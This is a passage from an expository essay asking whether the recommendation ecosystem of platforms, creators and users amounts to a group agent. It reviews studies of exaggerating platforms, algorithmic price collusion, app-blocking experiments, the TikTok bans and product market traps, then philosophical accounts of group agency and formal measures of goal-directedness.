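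The platforms also competed through their explanations. A third of the platforms used confident, one-sided praise, without inventing facts about the product, and took 73–78% of the top places. When the user agent recorded whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the customer's experience, the share taken by these exaggerating platforms fell to 36–41%, and purchases of the target rose by about 6 points. The experiment had only twelve simulated customers, so it is better evidence of how exaggeration can take over such a market than of how often it would.

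Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, work out mathematically when more platforms help. Let $r$ be the true value of an item to a user, between 0 and 1. A platform can report a higher value

$$A = r + \lambda(1 - r)$$

where $\lambda$ is how much it exaggerates. An item worth 0.4 becomes 0.7 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1 at $\lambda = 1$. If the user agent has no memory, there is an equilibrium in which every platform reports 1. The agent then has nothing to go on and picks at random, so the user gets the average item however many good ones exist.

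Memory improves matters. After each purchase the user agent compares the item's reported and true value and discounts that platform's later reports accordingly. Zheng and colleagues compare the result with staying on one original platform. Let $G$ be a lower limit on the average gain the user would get if all reports were accurate, $n$ the number of platforms and $T$ the number of purchases. If each platform exaggerates by a steady amount, the user does at least as well as before whenever

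$$T \ge \frac{n\,\Psi}{G}$$

$\Psi$ depends on how the agent updates its records and how random its choices are. If the agent always uses the latest discrepancy as its correction, $\Psi$ is less than 1. A gain of 0.1 would then require at most 10 purchases per platform, or 60 in total with six platforms and 240 with twenty-four. If the exaggeration varies, the requirement is stricter and the guarantee may not hold.

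Users can lose a lot while they are still learning which platform is best. Suppose the original platform always offers something worth 0.5, one of 99 newcomers offers something worth 1, the other 98 offer nothing of value, and all 100 report 1. Over the first 50 purchases, the user averages at most 0.03, compared with 0.5 from staying with the original.

In simulations with 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users with a record-keeping agent did 0.048 better on average than those who stayed on one platform, on the same scale from 0 to 1, but about a third of users were worse off. In markets built from Amazon products, the average result was slightly negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The best item among the 16 platforms was only 0.039 better than the original platform's item, and users lost more than that by choosing partly at random. So another platform helps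 if it has a better item than any already on offer and the user buys often enough to learn which reports to trust.

### Recommenders and prices

Sellers on a marketplace also compete on price, and many let algorithms set their prices. In earlier simulations, each pricing algorithm learned only to raise its own seller's revenue. The algorithms still settled on prices above the competitive level, although they did not communicate and had no instruction to collude. Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*.

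Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, add a recommender to such a market. Their simulated customers spend effort looking at each product, and the researchers estimated this behaviour from real data. Each seller's algorithm uses Q-learning, and the recommender decides which products each customer sees. When the recommender maximised the platform's revenue, collusion was stronger and prices were higher than with a random display, but prices fell to non-collusive levels when it maximised customers' utility. When it combined the two aims, prices rose steadily with the weight on revenue.

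The recommender has this power because a seller whose product it hides sells very little. Suppose it shows three of ten guitars, chosen for the customer's benefit. A seller who raises a guitar's price risks having it hidden, so the pricing algorithm learns to keep the price low. If the recommender shows eight, an expensive guitar usually stays on the page, and people who love its sound keep buying it. Xu and colleagues found that showing more products could therefore leave customers worse off, particularly when the products suited different tastes. Showing more did help customers when the products were nearly interchangeable.

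These are simulations, and sellers on a real marketplace can change their products or leave. Still, the results suggest that an outcome none of the algorithms' owners specified can depend heavily on one component. Changing the recommender's objective would be enough to end high prices across the market that an observer might blame on a conspiracy among the sellers.

### Blocking an app on one person's phone

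Removing a platform is a more direct test of whether the platforms together act as one optimiser of attention. If they do, the remaining platforms should recover the time users spent on the missing one. A large and lasting loss of that time would be evidence against the idea.

Guy Aridor's *Market Definition in the Attention Economy* (2022) describes an experiment the economist ran in spring 2021. He installed parental-control software on the Android phones of several hundred people, mostly recruited through universities. For one or two weeks, he blocked YouTube for 127 of them and Instagram for 124, and left 123 as a control group. Before the block, people who used these apps averaged 49 minutes a day on YouTube and 30 on Instagram. Participants did not know in advance which app he would block. They could still use it on a computer, but few used it much more there.

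| Change during the block | Instagram blocked | YouTube blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time on other social apps (for YouTube, all social apps) | up 22.7% | up 15.1% |
| Time on communication apps | up 10.4% | no clear change |
| Time on other entertainment apps | no clear change | no clear change |
| Total phone time, minutes a day | down 16 | down 51 |

When Aridor blocked Instagram, other social apps gained only about 4 minutes a day, while social apps as a whole, including Instagram, lost about 19. By rough arithmetic, the other apps recovered less than a fifth of the lost Instagram time. The fall in total phone time is uncertain in the Instagram group but clear in the YouTube group, where it roughly equalled the time people had spent on YouTube. The version published in 2025, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, concludes that participants shifted substantially to activities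 away from screens.

In an earlier version of the study, *Demand for Digital Attention* (2021), Aridor reports that people who had gone two weeks without Instagram used it less once they had it back. If the ecosystem held each person's viewing at a set level, their use should have gone back up.

Deactivation studies have had similar results. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. Participants reported spending less time on other social media too, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They still used Facebook less after the study ended. *SwitchTube* (2023), a study of a redesigned video app by Kai Lukoff and colleagues, cites earlier work in which limits on one platform did not shift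 people's time to others.

So when one person loses an app, rival feeds seem to gain only a modest part of the time that person spent on it. This is evidence against the idea that the platforms together hold each person's attention at some level. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because these studies, like the feed experiments, gave the rest of the ecosystem nothing to respond to. A few hundred students were too few for any company to redesign its product to win them over. Aridor also argues that in a longer shutdown people would change their habits and move to other apps together with their friends, so his figures probably understate how much time would shift.

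### Removing an app for everybody

Governments have occasionally removed a platform from a whole country. In June 2020, India banned TikTok, its leading short-video app, along with dozens of other Chinese apps. Instagram brought its own short-video feature, Reels, to India within weeks, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September.

This looks like a robust agent-agnostic process in Critch's sense, since other companies took over TikTok's role after it was banned. But Instagram had started testing Reels in Brazil in 2019, so the ban may only have sped up a change that was already under way. The return of the format also does not show that viewing time recovered. If people who had watched TikTok for an hour a day spent twenty minutes on Reels and twenty on Shorts, both services would gain a lot of viewing even though the total had fallen by a third. A fair test would compare the same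 people's total viewing before and after the ban with viewing in a similar country that kept TikTok. It would also have to allow for the pandemic, which was changing how much time people spent at home.

The American shutdown was much shorter. TikTok went offline late on 18 January 2025, just before a law against it took effect, and came back the next day. In the preceding days, many users had signed up for RedNote, a Chinese app. This shows that people can move together when they expect an app to disappear, but TikTok was offline too briefly to show whether they would have stayed away. Aridor suggests using outages such as the one that took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on 4 October 2021 to study where people go, but adds that an outage has to last long enough for meaningful substitution.

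The two events therefore bear on different claims. India's ban supports the claim that the ecosystem will supply short videos even if it loses its main supplier. It does not support the stronger claim that the ecosystem restores total attention, and the individual blocking experiments are evidence against that claim. Neither event gives much reason to think that rival companies act as parts of one optimiser, because an independent competitor would also rush to fill the gap.

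### What users would pay for everyone to quit

Even a full recovery in feed use would not show whose goals it served. People might return to feeds because they enjoy them, or because everybody else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separated these motives by asking US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram.

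The researchers asked students for their price in three situations. In the first, the student would quit alone. In the second, the researchers would also have offered the other participating students at the same university money to quit. In the third, all the participating students would quit together, and the student could either demand a payment for this or give up money to make it happen. The researchers told students that they might carry out one of their choices, so it was in the students' interest to answer honestly.

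| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | ask for $55 | ask for $47 |
| Others have been offered money to quit | ask for $39 | ask for $37 |
| Everybody taking part quits | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Many students who would not give up TikTok for less than $55 would therefore have preferred it to disappear from their university. 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay for everybody, including themselves, to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people choose to use a product, given that others do, but would be better off if nobody used it.

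The usual measure of a product's value to its users compares having it with going without while everybody else keeps it. If $u(0, X)$ is what a person feels as a non-user when a share $X$ of others use the product, then

$$\text{value when quitting alone} = \text{value of the product's existence} - u(0, X)$$

For TikTok, the averages give $55 = -24 - u(0, X)$, so $u(0, X)$ is about −$79. On this rough reckoning, people stay because being the only one without TikTok for four weeks feels like losing $79. The most common reason students gave for still using the apps was fear of missing out. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid an average of $65 for the others to quit.

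Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phones explained some of these answers. They ran the same experiment with map apps, whose users seldom make non-users feel left out. Students valued the existence of map apps highly, so the method does not produce negative values for every app.

The figures for Instagram are less clear-cut. The median user would have wanted $10 to join a collective exit, so the average depends on a minority with strong feelings. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the apps more. In a hypothetical question, though, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it. The collective exit never took place because the researchers could not recruit two thirds of the students at any university. Participants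 had put the chance of this happening at about 45%.

The trap has the same structure as Ana and Ben's choice between plain and bait titles, with users in place of creators. It also breaks the guarantee in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model that other users can never leave someone worse off than if that person were the only user. In that model other users only supply useful data, but on TikTok and Instagram they also make people worse off if they stay away.

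A rival app is unlikely to free people from such a trap. If all their friends moved to it, staying off the new app would be just as lonely as staying off the old one. Bursztyn and colleagues found negative values among students who used one platform and among those who used several. They add that companies have an incentive to make non-users feel worse, citing Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out anyone in a chat who does not have an iPhone.

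A recommender that ranks by predicted engagement treats a student who loves TikTok the same as one who would pay to be rid of it, as long as both open the app every evening. In both cases, the companies get the use they want. Many of these students use the app to avoid being left out, a goal that would matter much less if their friends were not using it too.

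## What philosophers require of a group agent

Many students who would pay to be rid of TikTok still open it every evening, which is what the company behind it wants. It is less clear whether the whole ecosystem, which also includes the students, the creators and TikTok's rivals, can want anything. That depends on what it takes for a group to have beliefs and goals of its own, and philosophers have given several incompatible answers.

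### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave one influential answer in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Building on it, List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets at least three conditions for any agent, whether a person, an animal, a robot or an organisation:

- It has *representational states*, which encode how it takes things to be.
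- It has *motivational states*, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

In List's everyday example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

Meta meets these conditions fairly easily. Its A/B tests and models of its users represent how things stand, and its business plans set out what it wants. When it judged engagement signals too noisy a guide to satisfaction, it trained a model on survey answers. Its employees may argue about all this, but List holds that disagreement among members does not count against a group's agency if the group's overall behaviour still makes sense only as that of an agent. (He treats success in predicting something as an agent as evidence of agency, whereas for Dennett it is what agency consists in.)

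A group can meet these conditions without a brain. List describes group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. Like a computer system, a company takes in information from many sources, combines it, updates its view and acts. The comparison has limits, because a company is made up of people and cannot act unless some of them do. Engineers create an AI system but are not part of it, and it may then run with little human help. A platform company combines the two, since people choose the weights and software picks each post.

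List does not count every collection of people as a group agent. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not one, and neither are workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. The strikers act together, but each remains a separate agent. A group agent also needs beliefs and goals that are coherent enough to act on, and a group can fail at this even when every member is consistent.

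### Three moderators and two premises

Suppose a platform's panel of three moderators must decide whether to remove a video about a home remedy. All three accept the rule that the platform removes a video if and only if it is both false and dangerous.

| | Is it false? | Is it dangerous? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chen** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Dora** | Yes | No | No |
| **Emil** | No | Yes | No |
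| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each moderator applies the rule correctly. But if the panel decides every question by majority vote, it holds that the video is false, that it is dangerous, that the platform removes all such videos, and that this one should stay. List and Pettit call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. The panel cannot act on its beliefs, because they support both removing the video and keeping it.

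The panel could vote only on the two premises and apply the rule to the results. It would then remove the video, although two of its three members oppose removal. It could instead vote only on removal and hold no view about falsity or danger, but then it could not explain its decision to the video's creator or use it to guide the next case. It could also let Chen decide everything, which would be consistent but would make the panel pointless.

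Voting on premises can even produce a conclusion that no member accepts. If there were a third requirement, that the video has spread widely, Chen might reject only the first, Dora only the second and Emil only the third. Each requirement would then pass by two votes to one, so the panel would remove a video that all three moderators would leave up.

The underlying difficulty is general. Let $J_i(x)$ be member $i$'s yes-or-no judgement on statement $x$. A group that votes on every statement separately forms its own judgement $G$ by a rule of the form

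$$G(x) = f_x\big(J_1(x), \ldots, J_n(x)\big)$$

List and Pettit proved that if the statements are logically connected, as in the example, no such rule can treat all members and all statements alike and guarantee consistent judgements whatever the members think. A consistent group may therefore have to let its view on one statement depend on its members' views on others, as the panel does when it votes on premises. The members' judgements together still determine the panel's, but an outsider can't work out the panel's conclusion about removal by asking the members about removal. This is one of the main reasons for thinking that a group can have attitudes of its own.

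A platform company has procedures for this. When an early stage of a recommender discards what a later stage would have ranked first, engineers can treat the mismatch as a fault and try to fix it. But if Instagram's models rated the garlic clip highly for home cooks and X's models rated it as dull for the same people, neither company would have any reason to care. The platforms never have to give a joint answer, unlike the panel, which needs a way to settle conflicts because it does.

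### What acting together requires

Other philosophers begin with people who do something together and ask what intentions they must have. In John Searle's example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, because each of them intends the run as part of something that "we" are doing.

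Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller tried to build such intentions out of ordinary ones. In their account, a member of a group must intend to do their part, believe that the conditions for success hold, and believe that the members mutually believe this. Searle objected with the case of business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing selfish interests, and expects the rest to do the same. They seem to satisfy the definition, yet they are not acting together. If they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way, they would be acting together, even if their careers were identical.

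Platforms could be in the same position. Suppose the heads of three companies each believe that fierce competition produces the best feeds, and each expects the others to believe it too. They are like the graduates without a pact. If they met and agreed to raise total viewing time by competing as hard as they could, they would be like the graduates who made one. Users might see the same videos either way, so an investigator could not tell from the feeds whether the companies shared an intention, and would need to know what the heads had said to one another. Inferring an agreement from the outcome would be risky, since the pricing algorithms in Xu and colleagues' simulation reached high prices without one.

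Michael Bratman, unlike Searle, thinks ordinary intentions are enough for a shared intention if they interlock in the right way. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint all of it green and the other all of it purple, they do not yet share an intention. Bratman requires them to intend that their detailed plans fit together. Plans that fit by luck are not enough if neither person would adjust them when they clashed.

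This requirement separates shared intention from a Nash equilibrium. Ana and Ben both end up using bait titles, but Ana does not want Ben's plan to succeed and would be pleased if his channel closed.

Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment, which begins when each person openly expresses readiness to take part. Nobody can then drop or substantially change it without the agreement of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may be too strict, because one person can't withdraw on their own. Gilbert's account still suggests a useful test for commitments, which is to ask who could fairly complain if somebody left. The rest of a quartet could complain if a violinist walked out in the middle of a tour, but cooks who make garlic videos have no grounds to object when one of them switches to onions.

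Small groups within the ecosystem share intentions, as when two creators film a video together or a team of engineers launches a new ranking model. The ecosystem as a whole does not qualify under any of the three accounts, because most of its members have never agreed to do anything together and many compete for viewers.

This does not by itself show that the ecosystem is not an agent. The encyclopedia describes a physics student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student cares about a career and a mortgage, not about the race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it without sharing its aim. In the same way, the ecosystem could have a goal that its members neither share nor know about. But anyone who claims that it does needs to show that it meets conditions like List and Pettit's, since the members' intentions would not support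 the claim.

### Whether only the members act

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig agrees with Searle that collective behaviour is more than a sum of separate actions. But he thinks this extra element can be explained without a group that acts. The sentence "we painted the house" appears to name a group and describe what it did. On Ludwig's reading, it says that there was one event with several agents:

$$\exists e \,\big[\, e \text{ is a painting of the house, and each one of us is an agent of } e \,\big]$$

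The formula refers only to people and an event, not to any further agent that does the painting. In his view, each painter's intentions make the painting a joint effort.

"The platforms made politics angrier" could then be true even if there is no large agent called "the platforms", because it would mean that many people contributed to one change. Philosophers disagree about whether people act jointly when they cause something that none of them intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of severe environmental damage. No polluter does enough harm to intend damage on that scale, and the polluters seem too loosely connected to intend it as a group. Political anger would raise the same problem if it increased as a by-product of many people's search for viewers.

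Ludwig's approach avoids positing a new agent every time two people carry a sofa, and his opponents are often just as reluctant to posit one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most people in the debate accept some version of two claims: that collective intentions are irreducible, and that intentions belong to individuals. Searle, for example, thought that "we" intentions were a special kind of intention but located them in individual minds. Philosophers who reject reduction therefore may not accept that the ecosystem has a mind.

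A panel that removes a video against the judgement of all three of its moderators is perhaps the hardest case for the reductive view, because "the panel thinks it should go" cannot be shorthand for what the moderators think. A reductionist can answer that the moderators did everything that happened: they voted, they accepted the procedure and one of them pressed the button. The two sides may agree on all these facts and disagree only about whether a good explanation has to mention the panel's own view.

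The ecosystem offers no obvious parallel to this case, in which the panel reaches a judgement that people then carry out. Ana and Ben's outcome can look similar because neither of them wants it, but it is a pair of bait titles, not a judgement.

### Thinking spread over people and instruments

A less demanding approach is to ask whether a group processes information, leaving aside its goals. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this idea, *distributed cognition*, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), partly by watching a navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on the two sides of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their bearings by telephone. One colleague logged the bearings, and another drew them as lines on a chart to find where they crossed. The team calculated the ship's position together, with each sailor and the instruments doing part of the work.

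Hutchins's team had a task but did not choose the destination, so a system can meet his standard without having goals of its own. *CogNarr Ecosystem* (2024), a proposal for helping large groups to deliberate online, applies a related idea from Watson and Levin (2023), who suggest that an organism can be defined as a collective of cooperating entities with a cognitive architecture. Under this definition, a coordinated group of people would count as a cognitive organism.

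The recommendation ecosystem fits Hutchins's standard well. As the garlic clip spread, information about what viewers liked passed through two rival companies and a dozen kitchens, changing from logs to view counts to new videos.

The ship's team also had a way to catch mistakes. Three accurate bearings should cross at nearly the same point, so a large triangle on the chart suggested an error. Each platform can check its own predictions against its users' behaviour, but nobody routinely checks whether the platforms' conclusions agree. The ecosystem also fits the definition in *CogNarr Ecosystem* poorly, because so many of its parts compete rather than cooperate.

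### What edit wars reveal about Wikipedia

A stronger claim about group minds comes from a study of how people edit an online encyclopedia. DeDeo (2014), in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, examined nearly a million edits to 62 heavily edited pages. Wikipedia's editors can *revert* one another's changes, and DeDeo measured how the risk of this fell during a peaceful run. After $k$ edits in a row without a revert, the chance that the next edit would be one was roughly

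$$P(\text{revert}) = \frac{p}{(k+1)^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance immediately after a revert. On average $\alpha$ was about 0.5. If $p$ is 40%, for example, the chance falls to 20% after three peaceful edits and to about 13% after eight.

DeDeo then tried to explain this pattern with a game-theoretic model. Each editor weighs the benefit of reverting against their attachment to the norm of leaving others' work alone, and guesses how the next editor will respond. In the simplest solution, where editors react only to the latest edit, the risk of a revert stays constant. To match the real pattern, editors must become more attached to the norm, and expect more strongly that others will respect it, as the peaceful run gets longer.

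But real editors seem unlikely to hold such finely adjusted attitudes. More than half of them were active on a page for less than a day, and at least 97% of the runs longer than five edits involved three or more people. DeDeo concludes that the beliefs and preferences in the model do not belong to any individual editor, and that psychological laws about group-level mental states explain the pattern. Two other results fit this emphasis on the group. People who had recently edited a page moved towards cooperation faster than newcomers, while recent use of the page's discussion forum made little difference.

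A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. Suppose half of all runs start in calm periods, when 10% of edits are reverts, and half start during disputes, when 50% are. The average risk straight after a revert is 30%. After eight peaceful edits it is only about 10%, because almost all runs that long come from calm periods. The risk has fallen by two thirds even though nobody has changed their mind. DeDeo acknowledges that the measurements average over different conditions and that the pool of editors changes. Two kinds of period would not reproduce the exact formula, but the example shows that a regular pattern in a crowd can arise without any change in the beliefs of its members or of the crowd itself.

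Wikipedia is more plausibly a group agent when its editors use a procedure to decide something. In January 2012, editors of the English-language site debated and approved a 24-hour blackout to protest two US copyright bills, and the blackout went ahead. The community had a view of the bills, an aim and a way to act on both. The same website can therefore be a group agent for some purposes but not for others, as when individual editors undo one another's work.

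DeDeo requires less cooperation among members than List and Pettit do, but expects group-level laws to be useful only where people's incentives are well enough aligned or people are committed to shared norms. A platform's engineers and the spammers they try to block meet neither condition.

### Agency between the user and the feed

All the accounts so far concern which person or group has agency. Mbioh's *Beyond Possessive Agency* argues that this is the wrong question for TikTok and YouTube, because agency there arises in the relation between users and recommenders. Mbioh borrows the theorist Karen Barad's term *intra-action* for relations that shape the parties instead of merely connecting things that are already formed.

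Mbioh's argument starts from how recommenders learn. They show users some content that resembles what they already watch and some that doesn't, and treat every pause, skip and replay as feedback. Users therefore train the system to hold their own attention and that of people like them. Mbioh argues that as the predictions improve, the gap between prediction and behaviour becomes so small that nobody can say where the platform's influence ends and the user's intention begins. In this account, the resulting pull belongs to the whole arrangement of user, data and software, whereas European and British law treats agency as something each user has.

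The football app discussed under retraining supports part of this, since its effect could not be divided between the app and the viewers. But the claim about prediction is less convincing. Mbioh suggests that predictions of measures such as watch time can be more than 90% accurate, while noting that large numbers smooth out individual randomness. An average can therefore be easy to predict even when one person's behaviour is not. In the stable version of the football model, the keen group's predicted and actual click rates were both 75%, yet on average one recommendation in four got no click.

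Mbioh's test also seems to exclude very little. A driver who follows a navigation app, and whose speed the app uses to redirect other drivers, seems to pass it. Even if relational agency is real, it exists wherever a person uses a feed, so there would be an enormous number of instances. Mbioh does not explain how these would combine into one agent the size of the ecosystem.

### The five cases compared

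The table applies the more discriminating conditions to five cases. It leaves out Ludwig's view, which gives the same answer for every human group, and Mbioh's, which is about relations rather than groups.

| Case | Beliefs, goals and action of its own | Members intend the result together | Information processing spread over its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform company | Yes | Some do | Yes |
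| Market for garlic presses | Prices may work like beliefs, but no common goal | No | Yes |
| Ant colony | Arguably, for some tasks | No | Yes |
| Wikipedia | Yes, when editors use a procedure to decide | Often | Yes |
| Recommendation ecosystem | Prices and metrics may work like beliefs, but no clear common goal | Only in small groups | Yes |

Every case meets the test of distributed cognition in the last column, so that test cannot be used to distinguish a company from a market. The ant colony is a more informative case because it has a fair claim to be an agent without managers, meetings or shared intentions.

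Some species of rock ant live in small crevices and have to move when their nest breaks. Scouts inspect possible sites and are quicker to recruit nestmates to good ones. When enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there. The number of ants at a site thus works as the colony's estimate of how good it is. In harsh conditions, the scouts start carrying when fewer ants have gathered, so the colony moves sooner but chooses less carefully. The same estimate can lead to different actions depending on how urgent the move is, which gives some reason to separate a belief-like state from a goal-like one. If a colony splits between two sites, it can later reunite at one of them.

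A worker ant also gains little from another worker's failure, because the workers depend on the same colony to reproduce. Garlic-press sellers, by contrast, gain customers when a competitor closes.

But competition between parts does not always rule out a single agent. Boer and Sileno discuss Watson, the IBM computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*. Its question-answering components competed to produce the best answer and a scoring system chose among their proposals, but Watson looked like one contestant from outside.

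Similarly, Instagram and Facebook may compete for the same person's time, but Meta can change both rankings, move engineers from one app to the other or close either of them. If the two apps' goals conflict, somebody at Meta has the authority to decide which matters more. Nobody has that authority over both Instagram and TikTok. Each company can believe, plan and act, but nothing combines their separate decisions into one.

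### Prices, metrics and shared data as beliefs

A defender of the ecosystem's agency can reply that an ant colony has no central decision-maker either. If the number of ants at a site can serve as the colony's estimate, then perhaps prices, view counts and shared data can serve as the ecosystem's. Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about markets in 1945, arguing that when tin becomes scarce, its price leads people all over the world to use less of it, though most of them never learn why. As DeDeo notes, economists readily talk about what "the market" believes without assuming that any particular trader believes it.

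Advertising prices and view counts are reasonable candidates for representational states in feeds. They reflect conditions elsewhere, guide behaviour and change when they turn out to be mistaken, and a traffic jam has nothing comparable. If people who watch cooking clips buy garlic presses, sellers bid more for places beside those clips, and creators who earn a share of the revenue have a reason to cook more. If viewers stop buying, the price is wrong, and sellers lose money and lower their bids. View counts carry information between companies, since a creator on X can see what is popular on Instagram and copy it.

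The supposed beliefs, however, are scattered. Each large platform runs its own auctions, counts views by its own rules, and keeps its most detailed knowledge of users in private logs. Advertisers who move their money to wherever it works best will bring some prices closer together, but nothing similar makes the companies' models of a particular user more alike.

Motivation is a bigger gap in the reply. A price combines what many buyers are willing to pay, but those buyers may have entirely different reasons for paying. Engagement is the obvious candidate for a common goal, but each company wants engagement with its own apps. If a viewer moves an hour from Instagram to TikTok, total viewing time stays the same, but Meta loses an hour and will try to win it back. Aridor's blocking experiment also gave little evidence that the platforms act together to maintain total viewing time.

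In some models, each profitable move by a creator raises a potential function. Creators respond to their own views and payments, though, and nothing in the system needs to store the potential or compare options by it, so it isn't clearly a better candidate for the ecosystem's goal. No ant stores a description of the ideal nest either, but a colony's readiness to move can change while its information about the sites stays the same. Someone who credits the ecosystem with a goal would need to find a similar separation, in which a change in the goal leads to different behaviour while prices and metrics stay the same.

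Platforms can deliberately move some way towards becoming a group agent. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. A member that finds a terrorist image or video can add its digital fingerprint to a shared database, and the others can then search for copies on their own services. The founders set this up together for a common aim, but each company still decides for itself whether matching content breaks its rules. As with the three moderators, acting as one agent even on this narrow subject would require a procedure that turns the companies' conflicting judgements into one decision they all carry out.

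## Testing whether one goal predicts the whole

Saying that the recommendation ecosystem has a goal implies predictions about its behaviour, and those predictions can be wrong. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about its code. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that this strategy predicts its behaviour.

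Other strategies suit other systems. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics and on what a thing is made of, and the *design stance* on what somebody built it to do. The physical stance works best for a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to find ways for an observer to calculate which stance to use.

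### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, express the choice as a probability. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. An observer who starts with no preference between the two watches the system for a while and then calculates

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over every goal the observer considers, and $M_d$ is the same average over every device. Both averages allow for some mistakes.

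They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one balloon, while each possible device reacted only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, it was almost certainly a device. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

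A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near 20 °C". The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer case, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is four words. The ranking model behind a feed is similar, because "it picks whatever this viewer will probably respond to" is far shorter than a list of the model's parameters.

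The answer depends on which descriptions the observer considers. The triangle that followed walls could not have counted as an agent that likes walls, because the observer's list of goals included only balloons. Orseau and colleagues also assume that somebody has already identified the system. For the recommendation ecosystem, the observer would also have to decide what the inputs and outputs are.

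### Acting differently when actions have different effects

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so an observer who only watches it could conclude that stopping water is its goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against definitions based only on what a system actually does, including the one in *Agents and Devices*. It proposes instead that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

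Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way on the rest. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start trying to go left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way.

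A further experiment tests whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake or only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. The same reasoning applies to a platform company that pursues watch time. If advertisers began to pay a flat yearly fee however long people watched, and the company then stopped pursuing watch time, that would show it had pursued watch time only as a means to revenue.

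Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that made it. A thermostat keeps switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody has rewired the heater to cool, so on its own it is not an agent by this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. A trained recommender whose parameters no longer change is like the thermostat alone. If sad clips began to keep viewers in the app instead of driving them away, it would go on hiding them until somebody retrained it. The recommender together with its regular retraining would adapt. Kenton and colleagues regard the training process as the source of much of the goal-directedness in simple agents.

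They also give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it is correct under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can change how each variable depends on the others in any way. The agents must also know about these changes. This may be possible in a software simulation, but nobody can do it to a country's creators.

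### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Neither a mouse nor a company pursues its goal perfectly, so a yes-or-no answer loses information. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. For one decision among $n$ options, the measure is

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

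where $d$ is what the system does and $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the probability that an agent with the goal would do it. The number $\beta$ represents competence. At 0 the imagined agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. The observer uses whichever level of competence fits best.

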